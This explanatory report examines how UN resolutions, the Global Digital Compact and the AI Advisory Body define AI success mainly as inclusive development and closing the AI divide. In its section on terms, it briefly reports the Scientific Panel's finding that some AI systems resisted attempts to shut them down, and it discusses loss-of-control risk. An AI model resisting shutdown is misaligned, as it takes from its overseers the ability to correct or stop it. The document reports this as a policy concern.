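# Inclusive development and equitable access as the United Nations' criteria for AI success

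## How the United Nations sets goals for AI, and how to read a success criterion from its texts

Since 2023 the United Nations (UN) has been defining a good outcome from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly in terms of development. It says AI should speed up the work against poverty, hunger and disease, and poorer countries should be able to use, build and govern it themselves. The General Assembly expressed this view in two resolutions in 2024. An expert report and an agreement among member states, the Global Digital Compact, followed in September of that year. These led to a scientific panel of 40 experts and a UN meeting on AI governance, which first convened in Geneva in July 2026. By then the early consensus among states had broken down, with the United States voting against. People still disagree about whether these goals crowd out concern about the gravest dangers of AI, leave room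 for it or help address it.

A success criterion is a standard for judging whether an outcome is good. Readers have to infer the UN's criteria from goals, deadlines, budgets and the duties of new offices, because no UN text has a heading called "success". To do this, they need some knowledge of who writes UN texts and what force those texts have.

### Who speaks for the UN

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly hands much of its agenda to six Main Committees, which debate draft resolutions and recommend them to the full Assembly, the plenary. According to the UN's account of the Assembly's powers, economic and financial questions go to the Second Committee, while disarmament and international security go to the First. In November 2026, the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The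 plenary was due to take it up in December, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН*. The draft left out military uses of AI. Because the committees divide the work this way, a text that comes through the Second Committee treats AI as an economic matter, and delegates who want to discuss AI in weapons have to do so in another committee.

The Security Council deals with threats to peace and does not set the UN's development goals for AI. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold a veto.

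António Guterres, Secretary-General until the end of December 2026, heads the UN's staff. A Secretary-General cannot legislate but can write reports, propose new bodies and bring experts together. In October 2023, Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). Its 39 members came from 33 countries and, according to the UN's page on *Governing AI for Humanity*, served in their personal capacity. The General Assembly, rather than the Secretary-General, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and appointed its members.

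UN agencies and programmes do much of the practical work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) promotes internet connectivity, the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) has a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs projects in developing countries. In the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (the Compact), member states invited these agencies to help, but only within their existing mandates.

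### What each kind of text can do

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states. A UN guide for students who simulate the Assembly's debates explains that these resolutions are not legally binding on member states and that only Security Council resolutions can be. The Assembly has more power within the UN itself, where it approves the budget, creates subsidiary bodies and gives them instructions. It can therefore set up a panel of scientists and tell it what to study, and such decisions take effect more or less at once. But it cannot oblige a rich country to share its computing power, because anything it asks of governments depends on their willingness.

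The General Assembly adopts a text by consensus when it passes without a vote. This does not require unanimity, since a state may object to several paragraphs in a statement for the record and still let the text through. Any state can end consensus by asking for a vote. In a recorded vote, the minutes show how each delegation voted, and the text passes if it gets a majority of those voting yes or no (two thirds for budgets and a few other matters). The UN's *Action Phase*, a companion guide, explains that because one objection can block consensus, sponsors make concessions to avoid it, but a hold-out who pushes too far risks a vote in which the majority takes the concessions back. The wording that survives is wording that every state could tolerate. It tends to be broad, and its breadth is weak evidence of what any one government wants.

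The same student guide puts the share of resolutions adopted by consensus at roughly 80 per cent, which overstates the recent record. The UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that 49 of that committee's 63 drafts in late 2025 went to recorded votes. States created the Scientific Panel without a vote in August 2025, but the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel therefore lacks the backing of the country that leads in AI. A US diplomat told the Assembly that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, as the news agency AP (2026) reported.

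Expert reports are not binding on anyone. The preface to *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN's AI Advisory Body, describes the report as a majority consensus that no member has to endorse in full, and no government signed it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Preliminary Report* in 2026, has a strictly scientific, non-political mandate. Experts can therefore write more sharply than diplomats, but their proposals gain official standing only if states later adopt them.

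### Why the UN starts from the 2030 Agenda

On 25 September 2015 the Assembly adopted the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, again without a vote. The Agenda, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015), contains 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and 169 targets, most with a deadline of 2030. The goals include ending poverty and hunger, reducing inequality, and improving health, schooling, energy and climate action. Targets with a plain number (7.1) mostly state a result, while those with a letter (7.a) mostly state the means, such as money, technology or research cooperation.

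Governments also pledged that "no one will be left behind" and that they would try to reach the furthest behind first. Taken seriously, the pledge sets a standard for distribution, so a rising world average does not satisfy it if the poorest countries are no better off.

AI texts begin here partly because developing countries hold most of the Assembly's votes. The Group of 77, the bloc through which they negotiate on economic questions, has 134 members, more than two thirds of the Assembly. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group in August 2025, when the Assembly created the Scientific Panel. According to the UN's record of the meeting, he or she tied the promise of AI to its use for the SDGs and named capacity-building as a core priority. The Group's members don't always vote together, though. The Russian draft of November 2026 received only 79 votes in favour, so at least fifty of them must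 not have supported it.

The Agenda is also convenient for drafters because every government accepted it in 2015, so a negotiator can take from it a purpose for AI that nobody will contest. The goals are badly behind schedule, which probably adds to the appeal of a technology that might speed up progress. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* rates 36 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data as on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent as progressing too slowly and 15 per cent as worse than in 2015. Official aid fell by 23 per cent in 2025. The UN's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, presents AI as a way to help accelerate nearly 80 per cent of the goals, then turns to the risks.

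### Five terms

The **AI divide** is the gap between and within countries in access to AI, in the means to build or adapt it, and in the benefits people receive from it. Two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). A country can narrow one part of the divide without narrowing the others. Its students may use a foreign chatbot every day while no local firm can train a model or adapt one to the local language. The UN Secretary-General warned in July 2025 that many countries could become mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it.

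**AI enablers** are the talent, compute, data, models and basic infrastructure a country needs to use or build AI. Basic infrastructure includes electricity, since a clinic whose power fails every afternoon cannot rely on software that reads X-rays. UN usage varies. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the Secretary-General's July 2025 report uses "foundations" for compute, energy, data, skills and models, and "enablers" for national strategies and international cooperation.

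**Capacity-building** is help that leaves a country better able to use, build or govern AI itself. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* describes one proposal from the Advisory Body, a network of centres that would give researchers expertise, training data, computing, and fellowships at universities and technology companies. A year's free subscription to a commercial AI service would widen access, but the country would be no more capable than before once the subscription ended.

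**Catastrophic risk** is the risk of harm that threatens very large numbers of people or humanity as a whole. One example is the use of AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. In December 2025, according to the UN, the General Assembly demanded continued human control over those systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Five of the nine opponents are outside the bloc of developing countries and have, or are widely believed to have, nuclear weapons: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The text came from the First Committee, which does not handle the development agenda.

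**Loss-of-control risk** is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the Scientific Panel found in July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The two risks overlap but are not the same, because a person could use an obedient system to cause a catastrophe, and a system that people cannot correct might do only minor damage.

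### Four places where a criterion shows

A success criterion is most visible in a text's **stated goal**, usually in the opening paragraphs. The goal shows what the sponsors could get others to agree to when agreeing required almost nothing of anyone.

**Commitments with dates** are more demanding, because people can later check whether they were met. Their strength depends as much on the verb as on the date. Under SDG target 9.c, governments were to "strive to provide" universal and affordable internet access in the least developed countries by 2020. No government was penalized when the deadline passed. In the 2024 Compact, states counted 2.6 billion people still offline worldwide and gave themselves until 2030 to connect them.

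Loose promises of **money** are harder to make, because before the Assembly votes on a resolution that would require UN spending, the Secretary-General has to estimate the cost and the budget committee has to consider it. The source of the money also matters. Member states are obliged to pay assessed contributions, while donors choose whether to make voluntary ones. Even assessed contributions arrive late. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.57 billion of its regular budget unpaid, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account*. A small budget for a goal may therefore mean that states do not care about it, or that the UN is short of money.

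Finally, there are the **institutions** that a text creates and the mandates it gives them. If an office must count something every year and report the figure to governments, the subject stays on the agenda long after the speeches. Otherwise it can be forgotten, even if the preamble mentions it.

SDG 7, on energy, shows how the four work together and where they diverge. Its goal is affordable, reliable, sustainable and modern energy for all, and target 7.1 commits to universal access by 2030. The world is not on track to meet that target. The World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026) puts the number of people without electricity in 2024 at 655 million, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and the pace of progress would have to triple to meet the deadline. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*, an analysis by an organisation that campaigns for energy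 access, reports that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, while the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. It projects that 644 million will still lack electricity in 2030.

International public finance for clean energy in developing countries came to $24.6 billion in 2024, slightly more than the year before. The least developed countries received $3.7 billion, about 15 per cent, and their share shrank because flows to them fell by 11 per cent. Around 80 per cent of all the finance was debt. This budget is better evidence of priorities than a small one would be, because the money exists and most of it goes to countries other than those furthest behind. Judging by where lenders and donors put their money, the working criterion is closer to "more clean energy in developing countries" than to "the furthest behind first".

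Five organisations, among them the World Bank and the World Health Organization, jointly maintain the SDG 7 data and publish them each year. Governments then review progress at the UN's High-Level Political Forum, which can ask questions but cannot compel anyone to act. The headline figure is the share of people with access to electricity, which was 92 per cent in 2024. This figure does not measure affordability, although both the goal and the target include it, and the World Bank notes that many households near a power line cannot afford the connection fee, the wiring or the service itself.

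## 2023 to July 2024: a safety summit outside the UN and two General Assembly resolutions on AI for development

The UN at first treated AI as more than a development question. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the Secretary-General and several governments spoke of catastrophe. By July 2024 the General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI, both about development. Governments had addressed severe risk outside the UN, in a declaration that 28 countries agreed to at a summit in England.

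### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

The United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting for 18 July. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres said that malicious use of AI could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction" and that its interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology was deeply alarming. He also said that the creators of generative AI, which produces text and images, had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future.

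In July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. The body would help countries get the most out of AI, reduce existing and potential risks, and run any monitoring that states agreed on. It could also support research on AI tools for sustainable development. His idea of success included both safety and development, and he ended by calling for a race to develop AI that is reliable and safe and that can end poverty, banish hunger and cure cancer.

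Two outside experts briefed the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about misuse and unpredictability. He said that a system that helps people understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon, and that developers release systems whose workings they do not understand. He added that no standards yet existed for testing the most advanced systems, so governments had no good way to hold companies to account. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, which Clark had not mentioned. Yi argued that nobody had given a superintelligent system a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding a solution might take decades. He suggested that the Council set up a working group.

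Of the 15 members, only Mozambique and Ecuador used the word "existential" in the English record. Mozambique wanted states to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. Its delegate also asked advanced countries to share technological knowledge and said that data, computing power, electricity and skills are unevenly spread worldwide. Ecuador's delegate applied the word to the use of robots in war and also raised the alignment problem, the question of how to ensure that AI serves people rather than destroys them. China's ambassador wanted humankind to keep the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also called for equal access for developing countries and accused "certain developed countries" of obstructing the technological progress of others.

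These speeches suggest that rich countries were not alone in worrying about severe risk. But they were only speeches, and the Council took no decision that day.

Several members doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. Brazil's delegate warned against treating a mainly civilian technology as a security matter, and said the General Assembly, where every state is represented, was the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana also wanted the wider UN membership involved. Russia's delegate saw no established link between AI and threats to peace, rejected any supranational oversight body, and complained that people avoided the subject of unequal benefits. He noted that 89 per cent of people in Europe had internet access, compared with 25 per cent in low-income countries. The United Arab Emirates cautioned against overregulation, which it thought could hold back innovation in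 emerging countries.

The choice of venue affected the content. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the Assembly, and both AI resolutions that followed came up under an agenda item on economic and social conferences. At the same Council meeting, the British government told members about the AI safety summit it was planning for that autumn.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The governments attending agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. Alongside the European Union, the 28 countries were:

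- Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa;
- Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States in the Americas;
- Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea in Asia and the Pacific;
- Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates;
- France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in Europe.

New Zealand joined in October 2024. Russia was not among them, and Rwanda was the only one of the least developed countries.

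The governments were mainly concerned with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced at the time, and narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. They expected substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", wording that covers both misuse and loss of control.

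The governments' commitments were much weaker than their warnings about the risks. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, to develop their own policies in response, including tools for safety testing, and to support an international research network. They said that companies developing frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They pledged no money and set no date beyond the hope of meeting again in 2024.

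In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments also hoped that AI would strengthen efforts towards the SDGs, and they welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. Almost all the planned work, however, was on safety. The words "United Nations" appear once in the declaration, as part of the SDGs' full name.

### The Advisory Body's interim report

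Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit opened. According to the UN, more than 1,800 people from 128 countries had been nominated. The body published an interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity* on 21 December.

They proposed five guiding principles. As SecureSustain's *Interim Report*, an outside summary, lists them, the governance of AI should:

1. include everyone;
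2. serve the public interest;
3. go together with the governance of data;
4. be universal and involve companies and civil society as well as states;
5. comply with international law.

These are mostly principles about who governs and on what basis. A government could satisfy the first principle by including poorer countries in discussions, even if no one there discussed severe risk. The second is broad enough to include preventing a disaster, but does not single that out.

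The members' central proposal was a list of seven functions that international institutions should carry out. In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) gave two examples, horizon scanning (a regular search for emerging risks) and international collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent to help reach the SDGs. The members also recommended stronger accountability and an equitable voice for all countries. Like Guterres's July speech, their plan covered both risk and development. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI three months later, before the final version of their proposals was ready.

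### Resolution 78/265: "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI

The United States presented its draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024), on 11 March 2024 with 54 other sponsors, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and South Africa. It eventually had more than 120 sponsors, including China and India. Russia, Iran and Cuba did not sponsor it, but none of them called for a vote, and the UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 21 March.

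In the first operative paragraph (the numbered part of a resolution, in which the Assembly acts or makes requests), states resolve to bridge the AI divide and other digital divides. In the second, they resolve to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI to speed up progress on the 2030 Agenda. They add that this standard of safety should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and equitable access. This clause is the closest the resolution comes to a rule for cases where safety and access conflict. A safety measure that kept poorer countries from using AI would be hard to defend under it.

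The fourth paragraph calls on states to help developing countries take part in making and using AI, with funding, connectivity, compute and expertise. The fifth, which has the firmest language on harm, says states should "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. The sixth encourages governments to pursue 17 measures "where appropriate". Several are standard safety practice: testing for risks before deployment, ways for users and outsiders to report incidents, disclosure of how developers manage risk, and investment in security.

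The resolution defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" as a single phrase, with no separate definition of "safe", and limits it to systems "in the non-military domain". It describes such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. Engineers would recognise reliability as part of safety, but a system can be oriented towards development without people being able to correct it or shut it down. The definition leaves out human control and makes serving development a condition of counting as fully "safe".

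The risks in the preamble follow the same pattern. States listed obstacles to the SDGs first, then wider digital divides, bias, discrimination, damage to reliable information and violations of rights, and finally accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors".

### Resolution 78/311: capacity-building

China's draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed in June, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July. China had 27 co-sponsors at the start, including Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan. Only four of them, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, had also been among the first sponsors of the American draft.

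By the day the UN General Assembly adopted it, the China-sponsored resolution had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States and two pairs of enemies, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. India, which had sponsored the March resolution, did not sponsor this one. In *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, the Associated Press reporter Lederer (2024) described a text urging rich countries to close a widening gap.

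In the resolution's first paragraph, member states again resolve to bridge the AI divide, this time by cooperating on capacity-building. The second paragraph encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans and to invest in it. The fifth lists technology transfer, staff training, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres as practical forms of help. In the last paragraph, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the challenges that developing countries face in building AI capacity. This is the only instruction in either resolution with a deadline, and he had to carry it out "within existing resources", meaning without new money.

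As in March, states limited the resolution to non-military AI, writing that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. They also reused most of March's definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but replaced "privacy preserving", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible" with references to AI "for good for all" and to a development-oriented information society.

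### The two resolutions compared

| Subject | 78/265, led by the United States | 78/311, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Help for developing countries to take part in developing and using AI, including with data and compute | "Equal opportunities" for states in designing, developing and using AI; wider access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills |
| Technology transfer | A call to mobilise it urgently, "on mutually agreed terms" | Encouragement to increase it, addressed above all to developed countries, "on mutually agreed terms" |
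| Human rights | Respect for rights throughout the life of a system; a call to stop using systems that cannot comply or pose undue risks | Respect for rights and international law; no call to stop using any system |
| Risk | A list of harms; testing before deployment, incident reporting, safeguards | A general reference to "potential risks and challenges"; an aim of minimising them; caution about open-source AI |
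| Role of the UN | A unique contribution to global consensus on AI | A central, coordinating role in international development cooperation |

The July text makes the bigger claim on access, because equal opportunity to design AI would take far more than access to its benefits. But the phrase is in the preamble, which makes no requests, and the text immediately qualifies it with respect for intellectual property.

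The Chinese-led July resolution uses a weaker verb on technology transfer than the March resolution does. It uses "encourage", while the March text uses "call upon", which is stronger in UN drafting. The July text is more specific about who should act, since it singles out developed countries and developing countries "in a position to do so", a group in which China could place itself. The qualification "on mutually agreed terms" matters more than either verb because it means that the owner of a technology can refuse. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and neither resolution required it to stop.

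China got some of its language on trade into the text. In July 2023 its ambassador had complained of technological barriers and exclusive clubs. A year later the Chinese resolution called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that China and the United States could each interpret as they liked. The earlier American resolution had nearly the same words in a long paragraph on the private sector, but the Chinese one gave them their own paragraph.

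The two resolutions differ most on risk. A ministry building a safety regime could take a fair amount from the sixth paragraph of the March resolution, including the testing that Clark had asked for in the Security Council, but very little from the July resolution, 78/311. This is partly because 78/311 is about capacity, and states reaffirmed the March text in its preamble. Even so, the drafters could have listed testing AI systems and investigating accidents among the skills that developing countries need, but they included neither.

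### What both leave out

Neither resolution mentions catastrophic harm, extinction, or AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. The closest passages are two items in the March text, one on sharing information about the risks of "advanced" systems and one on human oversight of automated decisions that affect individual users. The March text's fifth paragraph arguably also covers systems that endanger many lives, because they pose an undue risk to the right to life. But that paragraph is about using AI systems, and a dangerous system might do harm while its developers are still training or testing it.

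Agreed wording was already available. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Rwanda sponsored the March resolution, less than five months after they had accepted the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The American ambassador came close to that language when she introduced the draft. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that she spoke of the many existential challenges AI posed and said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", but the danger she went on to describe was AI-generated content in elections. Her government may have regarded the safety summits as the place for graver risks, or it may have doubted that 193 states would accept such language, and the resolutions are consistent with both explanations.

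Both texts also lack specifics that a development criterion needs: a target for how far the AI divide should narrow, a deadline, an indicator to measure progress, and a promised sum of money. Without anything like the numbered targets of the 2030 Agenda, nobody could tell in 2030 whether states had kept their promise to "bridge" the divide.

### Why neither resolution went to a vote

Two governments competing for the lead in AI each sponsored the other's resolution within four months. Sponsorship shows that a government supports a text but not why, so any explanation of their motives is partly inference.

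The resolutions required very little of states. Everything in them is voluntary, technology is transferred only by agreement, and UN agencies are to act within their existing resources. They also exclude military AI, the subject on which the two governments had most to hide from each other. Neither government had to accept inspections, and a state that disliked a paragraph could cite its "national circumstances" and continue as before.

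Both drafts offered help to developing countries, whose support the United States and China each wanted. A government that called for a vote on either one would have had to explain to more than a hundred others why it opposed help with AI. Russia and Iran could decline to sponsor the March resolution, and India the July one, without having to give that explanation.

The sponsors also accommodated each other's priorities. American diplomats said they had consulted more than 120 countries on their draft, and the final text included technology transfer and compute for developing countries. China's draft reaffirmed the American resolution and adopted its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and its language on human rights. Both powers could claim to lead the world on AI and development without changing their policies on chips.

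## September 2024: what the Advisory Body's report counts as success

The General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions committed states to bridging the AI divide without explaining how. The Advisory Body proposed some ways to do so in the final version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN published on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Compact. It recommended seven new bodies or arrangements, but set a more modest goal than the resolutions had because its members did not think anyone could promise poor countries equal access to computing power.

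### The members and how they worked

Guterres chose the Advisory Body's 39 members after a public call and government nominations. According to the United Nations, they had 12 months. Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika of Google chaired the group. Other members included Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, the Emirati AI minister Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Pakistani digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad, and Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about human extinction.

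After their interim report, the Advisory Body's members met more than 500 experts in 18 "deep dives", each on a single subject such as health, children or data. They also read over 250 written submissions and commissioned two surveys of experts, one on the risks of AI and one on its opportunities. Donors paid for the small secretariat, which the UN's regular budget did not cover.

Under the terms of reference, the members had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". These limits made it hard to propose a powerful new institution, and the members did not recommend one. Because the report is a majority consensus, readers cannot tell who disagreed with which proposal.

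### Three gaps

The members diagnosed a "global governance deficit" made up of gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

To measure representation, they took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which countries were party to each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019);
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019);
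- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024);
- a statement by ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the ministerial statement from the next AI summit, in Seoul (2024).

Seven countries were party to all seven AI governance initiatives the report examined: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 countries in the group of Western European and other states were party to at least one.

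The seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. One of the texts was the G7's own statement, so hardly any other country could have taken part in all seven, and that half of the finding depends heavily on the choice of sample. The count of 118 countries that took part in none is more robust, because joining any one initiative would have taken a country off the list. But it depends on excluding the UN's own texts. No member state had blocked the two General Assembly resolutions, so if the sample had included them, no country would have had a score of zero.

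The Advisory Body gave two reasons for including all countries in AI governance. The first is that people affected by a technology should, in fairness, have a say in how governments control it. The second is that partial agreements work badly. If only some countries adopt safety rules, the rest can compete by having weaker ones, and the Advisory Body warned of "races to the bottom" on safety and rights. Even a government that cares only about safety therefore has a reason to want poor countries to take part.

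Coordination is poor even inside the UN. The members listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Each agency sees its own part of the subject and deals with its own ministries. UNESCO deals with education and culture ministries, and the ITU with telecommunications ministries.

The members used the term "implementation gap" to mean that governments and companies make commitments and nobody follows them up. They also included the lack of AI enablers and of any international fund dedicated to AI capacity.

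### A panel, a dialogue and a standards exchange

Recommendation 1 was to create a scientific panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts, initially for three to five years. Its main readers would be governments that cannot judge AI companies' claims themselves. The panel would review existing research and publish an annual report on what AI can do, its opportunities, its risks and what remains uncertain. It would also publish a quarterly digest on areas where AI could help achieve the SDGs, but would issue separate reports on risks only when new ones emerged.

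Recommendation 2 was for a policy dialogue open to all member states, with contributions from companies and civil society. It would make no binding decisions and would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, perhaps once on opportunities and once on risks. Governments would compare their rules, discuss the panel's findings and, if they chose, report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

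Recommendation 3 proposed an exchange for technical standards on AI. The main international standards bodies had published three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but they shared no definition of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and identify gaps, but would not write standards itself. The proposal also had a development purpose, because small firms in developing countries had complained in the consultations that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

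### The capacity development network

Recommendation 4 would link training and research centres, ideally one or two in each region of the world. Existing centres could affiliate with the UN, so new ones would not need to be built. The Advisory Body compared the idea to a "distributed" version of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states pool money, equipment and talent.

A research team in a country without suitable hardware would apply to a centre in the network. Under agreed protocols, the centre would lend the team computing time and training data to train a model or adapt an existing one to a local need. The team could then test the result in a sandbox, a controlled setting, before the public uses it. The members thought this was affordable partly because expensive machines often sit idle and users could share them by the hour.

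The network would also train public officials to govern AI, offer online courses, and temporarily place promising people in universities or technology companies. The members wanted the training to include risk assessment and safety testing, so a country would learn to check AI systems while it learned to build them. The Chinese-led resolution of July 2024 had left these skills out of its description of capacity.

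The network could share only what its members contributed. If no centre in a region had spare computing power, or none wanted to lend it, better coordination would not make any available.

### The global fund

Recommendation 5 was to create a fund to pay for resources the network could not find. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute money or in-kind gifts such as computing time, models and curated data. An independent board with members from governments, business, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies would oversee the spending, and much of the money would go through the network.

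The members listed five uses for the fund: shared computing power, tools for testing models and developing them safely, governance and safety solutions that any country could use, data sets and research for SDG projects, and a library of models and data. Two of the five concern safety, so a donor worried about dangerous AI could have reason to support the fund, although the members did not say how the board should divide the money.

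The Advisory Body's members estimated the cost at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including gifts in kind, or less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. They knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a language model. The lower estimate would have covered only five such runs. The members therefore envisaged small and medium-sized models, such as one for teaching farmers in their own language, and expected users to pay reasonable fees towards maintaining the machines.

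### The data framework and the AI office

Recommendation 6 addressed missing or inaccessible data. About half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, one in Europe, one in Asia and the rest in North America. A model trained on them may work badly for patients elsewhere. Companies also sign exclusive contracts for valuable data, which shuts out smaller developers.

The members wanted a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for trade, to start negotiations on a global framework. Participants would first agree on definitions and principles, then on standards for recording where training data came from and how developers may use it. Practical arrangements would follow one at a time, including model contracts for sharing data across borders and regulated marketplaces for anonymised data.

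Another of these arrangements was the data trust, in which people or organisations let trustees manage access to their data on terms the owners set. A group of hospitals could let researchers use its records only to train a model that predicts outbreaks, while keeping its legal rights over them. This would help local developers who need data and give the people described in the data some control over how it is used.

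The framework would create no new data rights and would leave national privacy laws in place. Its products would not have to be binding, so a company with an exclusive contract could ignore the framework unless governments wrote its terms into national law or customers insisted on them.

Recommendation 7 was to create a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, partly staffed by people on loan from UN agencies. The office would report to and advise the Secretary-General, support the other six proposals, and keep in touch with companies, researchers and civil society. It would concentrate on civilian AI. The Advisory Body's members hoped that one office would cost less than a separate secretariat for each new body.

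### Putting a floor under the AI divide

The Advisory Body wrote that the fund would put "a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum AI capacity that every country should be able to reach. It did not promise more, because the most advanced computing power is something "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". A country with this minimum would understand what AI could do for its development, be able to adapt or build models for local needs, and take part in international projects, but it would not be able to compete with the leading laboratories.

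To show how far there was to go, the members wrote that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and that only one African country appeared in the top 300. They acknowledged in a footnote that this is a proxy. Most such clusters lack graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train advanced AI, so they are of limited use for that purpose. The figures come from TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that includes many used for weather or physics research and omits many of the data centres that AI companies run. The members also cannot have counted China as a developing country, since Chinese machines have long ranked high on that list. The figures support the point that computing power is concentrated, but they are a poor baseline for measuring progress.

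The idea of a floor was still loosely defined in 2024. Guterres defined it more closely in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" made up of some skills, computing power, data and models, a national AI strategy and international cooperation. He expected this minimum to be similar in size in most countries at first. He also sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where a country typically has a strategy, basic computing equipment in universities or government, and early projects in fields such as health and farming. An outsider could check most of these things, although the definition gives no figure for chips or trained staff.

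A floor sets a minimum level of access but does not limit the gap between the bottom and the top. If every country got a small computing cluster while the leading companies made theirs ten times larger, the UN would have reached its minimum, but the AI divide would be wider than before. When Guterres welcomed the report, he described the fund as a way "to bridge the AI divide", according to the United Nations, a larger promise than the members had made. The members' goal of a floor is closer to the 2030 Agenda's pledge to reach the furthest behind first.

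### Missed uses

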